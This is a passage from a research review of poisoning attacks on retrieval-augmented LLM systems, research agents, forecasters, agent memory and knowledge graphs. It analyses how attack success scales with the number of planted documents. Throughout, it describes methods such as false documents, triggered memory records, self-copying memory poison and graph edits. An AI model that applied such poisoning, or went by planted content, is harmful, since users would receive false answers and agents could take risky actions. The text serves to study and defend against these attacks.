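| Travel distance in a small block of flats | 4.5 m | 3.5 m | 6 partly correct |
| Width of an escape stair | 800 mm | 900 mm | 4 correct, 2 partly correct |
| Height of guarding at a roof edge | 1,100 mm | 1,000 mm | 6 correct |

Because the real value remained in every answer, the strict attack success rate was zero, and measuring disruption would not have detected the effect either. All six answers about roof edges received full marks under the rule, but a builder who followed them would put up a barrier 10 cm too low.

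Three provisions are too few to estimate how often such notices work. Even if they worked on only 37% of provisions, all three would succeed about one time in 20. The 18 answers aren't 18 separate tests either, because they concern the same three notices, so he reports them as cases and not as a success rate. They do raise a doubt about his larger experiment, which used the same scoring rule. Some answers there that kept the real value may also have recommended the planted one.

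Other automatic measures can also miss successful attacks. Chen and colleagues scored the same answers with an LLM judge and with a smaller model that classifies whether one text follows from another. When the retriever found the false document, the judge counted 78% of biomedical answers as successful attacks and the smaller model counted 10%. For questions about events, the figures were 75% and 23%. The researchers also compared both measures with human labels on the event questions. On a similarity scale where 1 means full agreement, the judge scored 0.96 and the smaller model 0.54.

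A faulty measure can also change the comparison between two attacks. On MS-MARCO, Zhang and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG's success rate was 58% when they searched for the target string and 73% when human readers judged the answers. For CorruptRAG, the figures were 89% and 92%. CorruptRAG's advantage was therefore 31 points by string search but 19 by human judgement.

### Known questions and small samples

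Most of these attacks assume the attacker knows the exact question. An attacker on the open web seldom knows how a user will phrase a question, so success rates there could be lower. Most of the tests also used only 100 questions per dataset.

Rewording the question makes attacks succeed less often, but the size of the drop depends on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues had an LLM rephrase each question before retrieval. CorruptRAG's success fell from 97% to 91% on Natural Questions and from 98% to 95% on HotpotQA, but from 92% to 74% on MS-MARCO, where the retriever found the planted text less often. *InceptionRAG* reports that, across five rewordings of each question, both of its documents still reached the model in at least 99.8% of cases. That test measured retrieval but not the model's answers.

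Chen and colleagues answer the objection most directly, because their attacker has to guess what people might ask about a document. They also ran 1,000 trials per dataset, and the lowest success rate was still 59%. In practice, an attacker can often predict the subject. The people who planted false customer-service numbers, for instance, could be sure someone would ask for the number.

In logic hijacking, the attacker gains another kind of advance knowledge by first asking the target system six questions to learn which sources it relies on. The attack may not need these questions. Without them, its success rate fell from 82% to 73% on Natural Questions, a drop that could be due to chance, and showed no real change on MS-MARCO.

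With 100 questions, a measured rate of 82% has a margin of error of about 8 points. That is precise enough to show that one document often succeeds, but not to rank attacks that differ by a few points. The *ToxicRAG* results are even less certain, because two experiments with the same stated settings on Natural Questions gave success rates of 88% and 71%, a gap that is hard to explain by sampling error. The researchers acknowledge that they ran each test once and that different attacks may have faced different questions.

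The studies of CorruptRAG and logic hijacking used the full benchmarks, with millions of texts, so small knowledge bases like those in *ToxicRAG* can't explain their results. Questions that the clean system already got wrong can't explain them either. When Zhao and colleagues counted only the questions that the clean system answered correctly, logic hijacking still succeeded on 79% of those in Natural Questions, 78% in HotpotQA and 38% in MS-MARCO.

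One document is much less effective when it has to change many facts at once. Chen and colleagues also tested a version of *MIRAGE* that altered facts throughout a document, any of which a user might ask about.

| Subject | Document retrieved | Success when retrieved | Success over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | 40% | 47% | 19% |
| Financial | 41% | 43% | 17% |
| Events | 90% | 18% | 16% |

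The retriever usually missed the poisoned document for biomedical and financial questions. It usually found the document for questions about events, but the model seldom repeated the false claim. Poisoned text was far from filling the retrieval places, and the success rate was far from 100%, so an attacker with this wider aim would have had much more to gain from adding documents.

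## Diminishing returns in research agents, forecasters and agent memory

When one poisoned document is far from certain to succeed, adding more can help the attacker, but returns usually diminish, meaning that the marginal gain (the rise in success from one more document) shrinks as the budget N grows.

### Plateaus, logarithmic curves and downturns

On a plateau, the marginal gain falls to zero and stays there. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the number of poisoned documents adds the same number of percentage points, so the gain per document keeps shrinking without reaching zero. Once a curve turns down, extra documents lower the success rate. The table gives invented success rates for three attacks, one for each shape.

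| Poisoned documents | Plateau | Logarithmic | Turns down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | 70% | 57% |
| 8 | 60% | 80% | 48% |

These attacks would look the same in an experiment that stopped at two documents. On the logarithmic curve, the second document adds 10 points, while the last four add an average of 2.5 each. No attack can follow such a curve indefinitely, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, which this curve would reach at 32 documents.

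In Zou and colleagues' budget experiment, the poison's effect levelled off as more was added. When Hu and Qu repeated bare statements, the effect declined from the second copy on. The systems in those tests searched at most once before answering. An agent that searches, reads and takes notes over many steps has more chances both to pick up a false document and to discard it.

### False conclusions in research reports

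Deep Research tools search the web many times for one question, take notes, and write a long report. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how many false documents it takes to change such a report. They took 100 research tasks from an existing benchmark, and for each task an LLM invented a false conclusion and wrote documents supporting it. In one case, the documents described a nonexistent setting in a real chemistry program. The researchers checked every false conclusion against authoritative sources, and kept a document only if five models with search access, including the one that wrote it, all labelled it misleading.

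They then added up to five of these documents to the material that two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, could search. Each agent ran on three different LLMs, for a total of six configurations. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion as its own. An LLM classified the reports, and its classifications matched those of human readers on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

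| False documents | Reports adopting the false conclusion | Marginal gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | |
| 1 | 54.7% | +54.7 |
| 2 | 59.5% | +4.8 |
| 3 | 61.0% | +1.5 |
| 4 | 60.3% | −0.7 |
| 5 | 58.3% | −2.0 |

With one document, the rate was already about 90% of the highest in the table. The 2.7-point fall after three documents looks like a plateau rather than a downturn. Each rate averages about 600 reports, so its standard error is roughly two points and the fall could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues also report that none of the six configurations rose steadily with the number of documents. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a rate based on 100 reports has a standard error of about five points and would fluctuate even if the true rate rose gradually.

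Adoption plateaued some 40 points below 100%, so it still had room to rise. Poor retrieval explains little of the plateau. With three false documents available, the agents found at least one on 91.5% of tasks, averaged over the six configurations, and adopted the false conclusion in about two thirds of those cases. If adding more documents had led the agents to find one on every task, and had persuaded them equally often, adoption would have risen by only about six points.

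The documents seem to have failed on the same tasks. If each had an independent 54.7% chance of success, at least one of two would succeed on 79% of tasks, and at least one of five on 98%. In the experiment, adding a second document reduced failures by only about a tenth. All the documents for a task argued for the same conclusion with the same invented figures, so an agent that had rejected one had little new reason to accept the next.

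### Why Gemini responded differently

Zhu and colleagues ran the same tasks on Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial tool. Adoption was 27% with one false document and 54% with three, then stayed between 50% and 56% with four or five. Each rate comes from 100 tasks, so the 27-point rise is about four standard errors and unlikely to be chance. Gemini also reached a plateau, but it took more documents.

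If each poisoned document had an independent 27% chance of working, the attack would succeed 61% of the time with three documents and 79% with five. This fits Gemini's results fairly well up to three documents, but the researchers measured a far lower rate with five.

How the agents received the false documents may explain part of the difference. The researchers could not change Gemini's own search, so they supplied the documents as local files and left its web search running. In DeerFlow and WebThinker, the documents appeared among ordinary search results, and the same document could turn up in several searches. A single document may therefore have influenced those two agents repeatedly, unlike a single file in Gemini.

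Gemini may also have needed more support before accepting a claim. Its adoption rate fell from 54% for documents credited to prestigious institutions to 8% for those credited to obscure ones, while the open agents' average fell only from 61% to 46%. A system this sensitive to sources might not accept a claim that only one source supports. But both explanations are guesses, because the comparison changed the model, the agent and the delivery route at once. Giving the open agents the same local files would help separate the two explanations.

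### The number of documents compared with timing, style and authority

For the open agents, several other properties of the false documents mattered more than their number. Each row of the table shows the lowest and highest average adoption rates when the researchers varied one property. The attacker was limited to three documents in every row except the one for number.

| What varied | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Difference (points) |
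|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the search results | 64.5% (end of the list) | 66.2% (top of the list) | 1.7 |
| Number of documents, from one to five | 54.7% (one) | 61.0% (three) | 6.3 |
| Authority of the institution | 46.2% (low) | 61.0% (high) | 14.8 |
| Style of the document | 37.5% (forum post) | 61.0% (research paper) | 23.5 |
| Time of first exposure | 40.5% (first search) | 85.5% (just before writing) | 45.0 |

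When the documents arrived after the final search, the agents adopted the false conclusion on 85.5% of tasks, compared with about 60% at the plateau. The plateau therefore reflects the conditions under which the documents were delivered, rather than the agents finding about 40% of the false conclusions unbelievable. Under other conditions, the same number of documents could succeed much more often.

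Agents that saw a false document early still had time to find other material, which seems to have helped WebThinker more than DeerFlow. When the agents saw it in their first search, WebThinker adopted the false conclusion on 28% of tasks and DeerFlow on 53%. When they saw it just before writing, the rates were 88% and 83%. An attacker who only publishes a page cannot normally choose when an agent will find it.

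Style is much easier to choose. Three documents written as forum posts persuaded the agents less often (37.5%) than a single document written as a research paper (54.7%), although someone looking only at the number of documents would expect the opposite. The posts were also shorter and less detailed, so the format may not be the only cause.

### How many articles it takes to flip a forecast

Some systems read the news and estimate the probability of a future event. An attacker can succeed partly, for example by moving a probability from 20% to 40%, or completely, by pushing it across 50%. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested such attacks on 500 questions whose outcomes were already known, mostly from prediction markets. Their knowledge base held 17.4 million news articles. For each question, the system could use only articles that a web crawler had collected in the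 60 days before the forecast.

The forecaster ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. It retrieved 20 articles, rated their relevance, kept up to ten, and summarised them. It then made five forecasts and took the median. The attack added one to ten invented articles per question, all suggesting that the event would happen. A forecast could count as flipped only if the system had put the probability below 50% without the invented articles.

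The next table gives the share of eligible forecasts that flipped. It also gives two measures of the gain over the row above, calculated from the published rates. Going from one article to three is log₂ 3 = 1.58 doublings.

| Invented articles | Forecasts flipped | Gain per added article (points) | Gain per doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | | |
| 3 | 70% | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 74% | 2.0 | 5.4 |
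| 10 | 89% | 3.0 | 15.0 |

Lu and Zhang call this return "roughly logarithmic". If it were exactly logarithmic, the last column would be constant. A logarithmic curve through the first and last rates gains 9.9 points per doubling and predicts 72% at three articles and 79% at five. The measured rate at five is 74%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 79%, so the curve only just fits.

It is also possible that the gain slowed and then picked up again. With five invented articles, about four of the articles the system kept were false. With ten, the false ones could push out nearly all the genuine news. The five-article run gives some support for this, because the average probability rose by 0.39 on questions where invented articles made up at least three quarters of what the system kept, compared with 0.22 over all questions.

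The average forecast probability showed diminishing returns throughout. One article raised it by 0.13, the next four by about 0.02 each, and the last five by about 0.01 each. The flip rate can behave differently because it counts only forecasts that cross 50%. If many forecasts are already at 45%, a small further increase can flip them all at once.

### What random variation and neutral articles account for

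Some of the flips in the table were due to random variation in the model's forecasts rather than false content. Lu and Zhang ran the clean system twice with different random seeds, and 12% of forecasts flipped between the two runs. A flip rate is weak evidence of an attack's effect unless it is well above this noise floor.

Adding any relevant article may also change a forecast. To measure that effect, the researchers added five neutral articles per question, which gave equal weight to evidence for and against the event happening. These flipped 30% of eligible forecasts upwards and 17% downwards. The larger share of upward flips fits a bias in the clean system, whose average forecast rose from 0.20 when it kept no articles to 0.46 when it kept three to five. The false content of five invented articles therefore accounts for about 74 − 30 = 44 percentage points.

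The neutral test used only five articles, so it does not show how much to subtract at the other budgets. One neutral article would probably flip between 12% (the noise floor) and 30% of forecasts. The net effect of one false article would then be 26 to 44 points. If it is 26, four more false articles add 18 points, and if it is 44, they add nothing. Much of the flip curve's early rise may therefore come from the number of articles rather than from what they claimed.

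The effect is clearer in the average probability. Five neutral articles raised it by 0.036, and subtracting this leaves a net effect of 0.18 for five false articles. For one false article, the net effect would be between 0.09 and 0.13. At either end of that range, the additional false articles had a real effect, though a modest one compared with the first.

These forecasters were also weak even without poisoning. Forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. The clean system scored 0.250, the same as answering 50% every time. Always answering 15%, the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.127. Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger models may be more sceptical.

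Improving the forecaster's accuracy did not protect it from false articles. The researchers told the same model to give more weight to how rarely such events happen, and let it keep at most five articles, chosen more strictly. Its clean score improved to 0.184, but five false articles flipped 77% of eligible forecasts, 54 percentage points more than neutral articles did. On average, 3.7 of the five articles it kept were false. The stricter filter removed genuine articles more readily than false ones because the false ones were written to suit the question. The share of false articles in the context also affected how well a defence worked. Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median nearly cancelled the effect of one false article, but not of five.

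Two results seem to contradict the Deep Research study. First, relabelling the invented articles as coming from major news agencies or obscure websites did not change the forecasts, whereas a source's authority affected the research agents. The forecaster reduced each article to bullet points before using it, which may have removed the publisher's name, and its model was much smaller.

The studies also appear to conflict on search rank. Lu and Zhang found that the average forecast rose by 0.26 when a false article ranked first and by 0.08 when the highest-ranked false article was seventh or lower, while Zhu and colleagues found that rank hardly affected research agents. But Zhu and colleagues moved the same documents up and down a list, whereas Lu and Zhang compared different questions. A question on which the false articles rank low probably has more good genuine coverage, which could explain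 the smaller shift.

### Planting records in an agent's memory

Many agents keep a memory, a knowledge base to which they add records of earlier tasks or conversations. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the records that resemble it. An attacker may have direct access to the memory, or may get the agent to read something that it then saves.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) made an early test of direct access in *AgentPoison*. Their attack uses a trigger, a short phrase that makes the agent retrieve the planted records when it appears in a request. They planted 20 records among about 23,000 in a driving agent, four among 10,000 in a question-answering agent, and two among 700 in an agent for health records. On average, the agent retrieved only planted records in 81% of tests, and the attack achieved its final aim in 63%. They put the poisoning rate below 0.1%, although two records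 in 700 is nearly 0.3%.

With only one planted record, average retrieval success was still 62%. The stated definition counts a retrieval as successful only if every retrieved record is poisoned, so a single planted record can succeed only if the agent retrieves one record at a time. The 62% may therefore come from a different retrieval depth or a looser count, which makes comparing it with the 81% unreliable.

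Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, varied the number more systematically, from one to four planted records among 8,000 genuine ones. They measured how often a planted record ranked first for a request containing the trigger. With their own attack, this happened on nearly every request when there was one planted record and on every request when there were two or more, so further records could not raise the rate. AgentPoison and MINJA, an earlier attack that works through ordinary conversation, needed more records to reach similar rates.

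Extra MINJA records also lowered the agent's accuracy on questions the attacker was not targeting, from 50% with one planted record to below 20% with four. An attacker who wanted to remain unnoticed would have reason to stop early, even if more records still improved retrieval.

An attacker can plant many more records than survive. Many memory systems use an LLM to extract what seems important from a conversation and rewrite it before saving. When Wang and colleagues ran AgentPoison against a plain store, it succeeded on 43% to 72% of requests, depending on the agent. Against LangMem and Mem0, two systems that rewrite, it succeeded on at most 2%. In the medical agent with Mem0, only 7% of planting attempts left both the trigger and the false content in memory.

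How often an attack gets into memory also depends on what writes the memory. In an agent called Hermes, the main model decides what to remember. When that model was Claude Opus 4.6, 20% of attempts with the newer attack got into memory. The rate was 92% in a different set-up, where Claude only answered requests and separate software wrote the memory.

### When more planted records have no effect

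Adding poison can also make little difference while the success rate is near zero, when the added records rarely reach the model. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that tried to make a health-record agent return one patient's data when asked about another. With two planted records in an otherwise empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini. When the memory already held six correct records, two of them about the same patient, success fell to about 6%. Raising the number of planted records from two to four made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected it to help.

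The likely cause is that this agent ranks records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, and passes the closest three to the model. The planted records contained extra text about the second patient, so they were further from a plain request than the correct records. The two added records were of the same kind, so they were no closer.

Retrieving more records helped the attack. With four planted records, success rose from 6% to 20% when the agent retrieved five records, and to 38% when it retrieved ten. Since there were six correct records and four planted ones, the agent may have been reading its whole memory when it retrieved ten. Success was still below the 62% reached with an empty memory, presumably because the context also included the correct records. The test used one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the attack, so the rates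 could be quite different elsewhere.

Variety among the records can matter even when their number stays the same. *MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that planted three records to make an agent choose a risky tool, such as one that shuts down a server, over a safe one. On one benchmark, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time with three records of different kinds (a supposed fact, a past incident and a policy) and 59.4% of the time with three records of one kind.

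The researchers attribute the difference to persuasion, since the varied records seem to confirm one another from separate angles. Differences in retrieval probably explain about half of it. The agent retrieved at least one planted record on 93.8% of tasks with the varied set and 81.5% with the uniform set. If the agent never chose the risky tool without seeing a planted record, the attack succeeded on 84% of the tasks where one was retrieved with the varied set and 73% with the uniform set, a gap of 11 points rather than 19. With the number of planted records fixed, the varied set's success rate fell to 43.1% as genuine records grew from 300 to 2,000.

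### When one planted record becomes several

An agent's memory can also multiply poison without further help from the attacker. If the agent retrieves a planted instruction and acts on it, it may save a record of what it did, and that record also carries the instruction. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) traced this process in five memory systems. They inserted one poisoned text into something the agent read during its first task, then let it do more tasks and update its memory as usual.

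The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna with poison that the researchers tuned to each memory system. A copy here is any poisoned record that appeared after the first task.

| Memory system | Later tasks on which the agent retrieved poison | Share of those that involved a copy | Later tasks on which the agent did what the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93% | 63% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 31% | 37% | 9% |
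| Letta | 72% | 54% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 72% | 46% | 21% |
| Memora | 93% | 52% | 30% |

Every row reports an attack with one planted record, but the number of poisoned records in memory could grow. Before tuning, copies were involved in 18% to 40% of the retrievals. A success curve plotted against the number of planted records would not show this growth, and two memory systems with the same number of planted records could contain quite different amounts of poison by the tenth task.

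Adding genuine records made the agent retrieve poison less often. In a separate test that mixed several kinds of task, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. Letta then retrieved poison on 8% of later tasks instead of 56%, and the agent never did what the attacker wanted. In A-MEM and Memora, retrieval fell by more than 30 percentage points, but retrieved poison worked about as often as before.

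Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned memories can make an instruction look like an established requirement. The agent would then be strengthening the attack by making extra copies of the poison. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because copies tend to appear where the poison has already worked. Tasks with copies would therefore show more successful attacks even if the copies had no effect. Planting a known number of records and preventing the agent from making more would test whether the number of copies matters.

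## When the knowledge base is a graph of facts

Some knowledge bases store facts as a graph instead of as passages of text. Poison in a graph is a false connection between two things, and a single false connection can affect the answers to several questions.

A knowledge graph consists of triples. Each triple links two entities by a relation, as in "footbridge – builder – Holm & Sons", and forms one edge of the graph. Some graphs exist independently of any question-answering system, such as Wikidata, a public graph that users can edit. Some question-answering systems instead build their own graph from text. In Microsoft's GraphRAG, an LLM reads the documents passage by passage and extracts entities and relations, and the software merges what it finds about each entity. The software also groups closely connected entities into "communities", which the LLM summarises. LightRAG, the system in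 He's experiment on building regulations, works in a similar way.

An attacker can add a false edge directly to a public graph. If an LLM builds the graph from text, the attacker has to write text from which the LLM will extract the false edge.

The system finds the entities that match a question, then either collects the edges around them or follows a chain of edges from one entity to the next. It gives these facts to the model as text, sometimes with passages and community summaries.

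### One false edge in Tarrow

Suppose a graph about Tarrow holds the first five edges in the table below. Three questions depend on the edge that names the footbridge's builder: what the firm's home town was, who owned it, and what else it built. An attacker adds a false edge naming Pell & Co as the builder. If the graph already holds facts about Pell & Co, the system can follow the false edge to true facts about the wrong firm and get all three answers wrong.

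If the graph holds nothing else about Pell & Co, the system can't follow the false edge to a wrong answer for these questions. It may not even retrieve the edge. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *GraphRAG under Fire* that GraphRAG ranks edges partly by degree, the number of edges an entity has. The table uses a simplified version of this ranking that adds the degrees of the two entities an edge connects.

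| Edge | Score with the false edge alone | Score after four more edges about Pell & Co |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge – builder – Holm & Sons | 7 | 7 |
| Holm & Sons – home town – Marwick | 5 | 5 |
| Holm & Sons – owner – Ada Holm | 5 | 5 |
| Holm & Sons – other work – Marwick Pier | 5 | 5 |
| Footbridge – river – Tarr | 4 | 4 |
| False: Footbridge – builder – Pell & Co | 4 | 8 |
| Each supporting edge about Pell & Co | | 6 |

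If the system passes the four top-ranked edges to the model, the false edge isn't among them without supporting edges. With four supporting edges, the false edge ranks first, and two of the supporting edges rank third and fourth. The model then reads the names of both builders but details about only Pell & Co. A fifth supporting edge couldn't move the false edge any higher.

### Up to 20 false triples per question

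*RAG Safety* tests poisoning on four systems that answer from an existing graph. For each question, GPT-4 suggested wrong answers, and the researchers kept five that matched entities already in the graph. They added up to four triples for each wrong answer, placing it at the end of a plausible chain of facts. Each question therefore had at most 20 false triples, compared with an average of about 4,200 genuine ones in the part of the graph supplied with it.

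The table shows results on WebQSP, a set of 1,628 questions, before and after the attack. Many of these questions have several correct answers, and the systems can return a list.

| System | At least one correct answer | First answer correct | Whole list correct | First answer planted, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 86% → 76% | 80% → 48% | 46% → 9% | 43% |
| GCR | 90% → 86% | 79% → 69% | 44% → 35% | 14% |
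| G-retriever | 72% → 67% | 64% → 60% | 32% → 26% | 15% |
| SubgraphRAG | 80% → 76% | 77% → 66% | 51% → 28% | 19% |

The attack looks most severe when the whole list of answers has to be correct, because one added wrong answer makes the list incorrect. The stated aim was to make the correct answer disappear, but the poison mostly added wrong answers next to correct ones, and the share of questions with no correct answer rose by only 4 to 10 percentage points.

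In one case, the question was which language people speak in the country that appointed Michelle Bachelet to office. Before the attack, RoG answered Spanish. Afterwards it retrieved six false chains and one genuine one, and answered Italian, German, French and Spanish. It left out Portuguese and Dutch, although it had retrieved a chain for each.

The content of the triples mattered much more than their number. When the researchers added 20 random false triples about the entity in the question, the share of correct first answers from RoG fell only from 80% to 77%.

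They also varied the number of triples per wrong answer for RoG and GCR. The attack grew stronger up to about four triples per answer and then changed little. For RoG, they point out that few completely correct lists were left to spoil. That can't explain the plateau for GCR, which still got 35% of lists right at four triples per answer. At that budget, false triples already reached the model on over 90% of questions, at least for RoG and SubgraphRAG. Even when they did, SubgraphRAG repeated a planted answer on only about half of the questions in CWQ, a harder question set. More triples for the same wrong answer may have repeated a claim that the model had already rejected.

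Each question has five wrong answers, so even one triple per wrong answer adds five false triples. The sweep therefore doesn't show the effect of a single false edge. It also doesn't show whether poison meant for one question affects the answers to others, because each question came with its own part of the graph and the researchers poisoned each part separately.

The systems differed widely in how much they lost. In the main test, GCR lost 10% of its F1 score, which here measures how well the answer list matches the correct one. The researchers suggest that GCR resisted better because one model proposes answers and a second, general-purpose model, GPT-3.5 in this test, makes the final choice. But the second model can't be the whole explanation, because RoG still lost 36% when it used GPT-3.5 to write its answers. The way GCR finds and proposes chains of facts probably accounts for much of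 the difference.

### Relations that several questions share

False statements written for plain RAG often work less well in graphs built from text. Liang and colleagues tested *PoisonedRAG* texts, five per question, on plain RAG and on GraphRAG. They then tried GRAGPoison, an attack designed for graphs, which finds relations that several questions depend on and plants a competing relation for each. For example, questions about how to detect and how to mitigate the malware Stuxnet both depend on the technique that Stuxnet uses, so a false relation about the technique can affect both answers.

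| Questions | *PoisonedRAG* texts, plain RAG | *PoisonedRAG* texts, GraphRAG | GRAGPoison, GraphRAG | Questions per poisoned relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MuSiQue) | 88% | 58% | 89% | 3.4 |
| Geography | 72% | 59% | 76% | 3.4 |
| Medicine | 70% | 59% | 76% | 3.2 |
| Cyber-security | 97% | 68% | 96% | 2.3 |

These rates count any wrong answer as a success, including mistakes that the clean system would have made.

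Liang and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary poison is less effective. First, the LLM that builds the graph may leave out a false statement or favour the genuine account when it processes both together. Second, a false edge that does enter the graph often joins entities with few other connections, so it ranks low, like the lone edge about Pell & Co.

GRAGPoison needs several texts for each relation, but the same texts can target several questions. By default it writes three versions of the false relation and one text for each of five supporting entities. These eight texts per relation work out to about 2.4 to 3.5 per question, compared with five for *PoisonedRAG*. The total length of poison per question was also 16 to 32% lower. These reductions depend on the target questions sharing relations.

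Two budget sweeps show diminishing returns. Using three versions of the false relation instead of one increased success substantially, but further versions added little. Adding three supporting relations where there had been none increased success by 40 to 60%, while using ten instead of five added only about 1%. The worked graph suggests this is because support helps only until the false edge ranks high enough for the system to retrieve it. Repeating the existing texts also had little effect. The attacker in these sweeps knew the structure behind each question, so one who had to guess it might need more text.

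A larger graph did little to protect the system. When the researchers increased the source text from a quarter of the MuSiQue collection to all of it, the attack's success rate fell only from 92.5% to 89.2%. The amount of poison per question also fell, from 143 to 122 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers suggest that a larger graph contains more relations that questions share.

### False histories and linked texts

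An attacker can also tie the false claim to facts already in the graph. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts from a true fact and invents later events that lead to the false answer. The true fact connects the poison to a genuine community, and the dates make the false answer look like the latest development.

The table compares this attack with three others on several systems, with success averaged over three sets of questions. GraphRAG and LightRAG each have a local search, which looks for individual entities and relations, and a global search, which covers broader themes.

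| Attack | Plain RAG | GraphRAG, local | GraphRAG, global | LightRAG, local | LightRAG, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG* | 80% | 40% | 11% | 33% | 27% |
| CorruptRAG | 80% | 54% | 19% | 58% | 42% |
| GRAGPoison | 80% | 54% | 11% | 49% | 37% |
| KEPo | 80% | 72% | 32% | 65% | 50% |

All four attacks worked equally well on plain RAG, so the differences come from how the graph systems process the poison. Every attack did worse in global search, which in GraphRAG compares the question with summaries of whole communities. A small amount of poison seldom changes a summary much.

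On GraphRAG, the attack's success rate rose quickly as the poisoned text grew to about 100 words, more slowly from there to 120, and hardly at all after that. Chen and colleagues suggest that texts of under 60 words are too short to describe both the true fact and the false one. Length made little difference in Zou and colleagues' tests on plain RAG, but plain RAG doesn't convert the poisoned text into a graph.

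An attacker with several target questions can also invent relations that link the texts for those questions into a larger community. Success rose with the number of linked texts, but more slowly after five, and it dipped slightly at eight. Chen and colleagues think the later texts were less closely related and so supported each other less. The dip could also be noise, since linking raised average success by only 1 to 2 percentage points on each system in the main tests.

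These linked texts have different target answers, so eight of them are not equivalent to eight poisoned texts for one question. The dip is therefore not evidence that too much support for a single false answer backfires.

### Sixty changed words

An attacker may not need to add any facts. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) made small edits to existing documents so that the LLM would build a broken graph. They changed pronouns and names to make it harder to tell when two mentions referred to the same entity. In Tarrow, such an edit could split Holm & Sons into two entities, one connected to the footbridge and the other to Marwick. The graph would then no longer connect the bridge to its builder's home town.

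The researchers changed 60 of the 134,072 words in their copy of a Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War, or 0.045%. GraphRAG's accuracy on questions about the text fell from 95% to 50%, and LightRAG's from 90% to 45%. A comparison attack that replaced words with similar ones lowered both systems' accuracy only to 85%.

The drop in accuracy is large, but the test had only 20 to 30 questions per document. With 20 questions, GraphRAG would have gone from 19 correct answers to 10. The edits don't aim at any particular wrong answer, so the result measures disruption. Although the edits changed a low percentage of the words, only 28% of the original edges remained when GraphRAG processed the edited text. The total number of edges stayed about the same. Some of the change in edges may have nothing to do with the edits, because an LLM can extract different edges each time it reads the same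 text.

Wen and colleagues also tested a version that targets specific answers. It picks the passages with the most influence on the relevant part of the graph and has an LLM rewrite them. The attack succeeded 56% of the time with one rewritten passage, 81% with two and 91% with three, then levelled off. If each passage had an independent 56% chance of succeeding, the rates would be about 80% for two and 91% for three, very close to those measured, but a fourth would have raised success to about 96%. The attack chooses the most influential passages first, so the fourth may have had little left to change.

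### Graph and text poisoning on the same system

He compared a graph attack with a text attack on the same LightRAG system, using the same questions and five passages per target. The text attack was the one whose success rose with the number of passages. The graph attack was adapted from GRAGPoison. For each target, it used an entity that also appeared in another part of the regulations and added a rival relation that misstated where a rule applied.

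He had registered the prediction that the graph attack would succeed more often, but it succeeded on 22 of the 150 targets, compared with 33 for the text attack. On 20 targets only the text attack succeeded, and on nine only the graph attack did. If the two were equally effective, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The experiment doesn't support the prediction, but it doesn't firmly establish that text poisoning works better either.

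He could not construct graph poison for seven targets and counted them as failures. Leaving them out changes the score only to 31 against 22. The answers cited nearly all the planted passages in both attacks, so poor retrieval doesn't explain the gap. The gap was also smaller for disruption (about 51% for the graph attack and 61% for the text attack) than for full success.

These figures seem to conflict with the results of Liang and colleagues, who also tested LightRAG. GRAGPoison succeeded on 77 to 95% of their questions, and *PoisonedRAG* on 57 to 63%. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because Liang and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, while He used strict ASR. On the looser standard, He's graph attack would have succeeded about half the time instead of 15% of the time.

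He also left out GRAGPoison's claim that the false relation is more recent than the true one, which may be the most effective part of the attack. When Liang and colleagues removed that claim on GraphRAG, success fell by an average of 18 percentage points, more than for any other feature they removed. He left it out because he wanted the comparison to test the target of the attack rather than the story in the text. His false amendment notices did make that claim, and every answer repeated it.

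The KEPo experiments also suggest that how a poisoned text explains its false answer may matter more than what the attack targets. CorruptRAG wasn't designed for graphs, but its texts give reasons to reject the correct answer, and on LightRAG it beat GRAGPoison in both kinds of search. GRAGPoison beat *PoisonedRAG*, whose texts mostly just assert a false answer.

The questions also differed. Liang and colleagues wrote questions that require a chain of at least two facts, so a false relation in the middle can change the answer. Most questions in He's study asked for a value that the regulations state in one place, such as the required width of a stair. When the model can read that value directly, a false relation elsewhere in the graph has less chance to interfere.

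Using five passages for every target also removed one of GRAGPoison's main advantages, which is that the same poison can reach several questions. He later looked separately at the 60 targets where the attacked entity was shared with another target. The text attack led by 11 to 9 on those and by 20 to 13 on the other 83. The gap was narrower where entities were shared, as we would expect from how GRAGPoison works, but the numbers are too small to show a real difference.

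He tested the graph attack only with five passages, so its success with one or three is unknown. Its success might already have levelled off at those counts, or the attack might have needed more supporting edges to work.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of poisoning the graph. LightRAG uses every document both as text and as a source of edges, so either attack could influence the model through the text or the graph. The text attack added more new relations to the graph than the graph attack did, 7,186 compared with 6,416. The text attack still worked when He switched the graph off, but he didn't run the graph attack that way.

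## How defences change the curve

Most of the success curves so far come from systems with no defence against poisoning. A defence can change the shape of a curve as well as lower it. Some defences work only while poisoned texts are in the minority, so an attacker gains by planting more. Others look for texts that resemble one another, so an attacker may do better by planting fewer.

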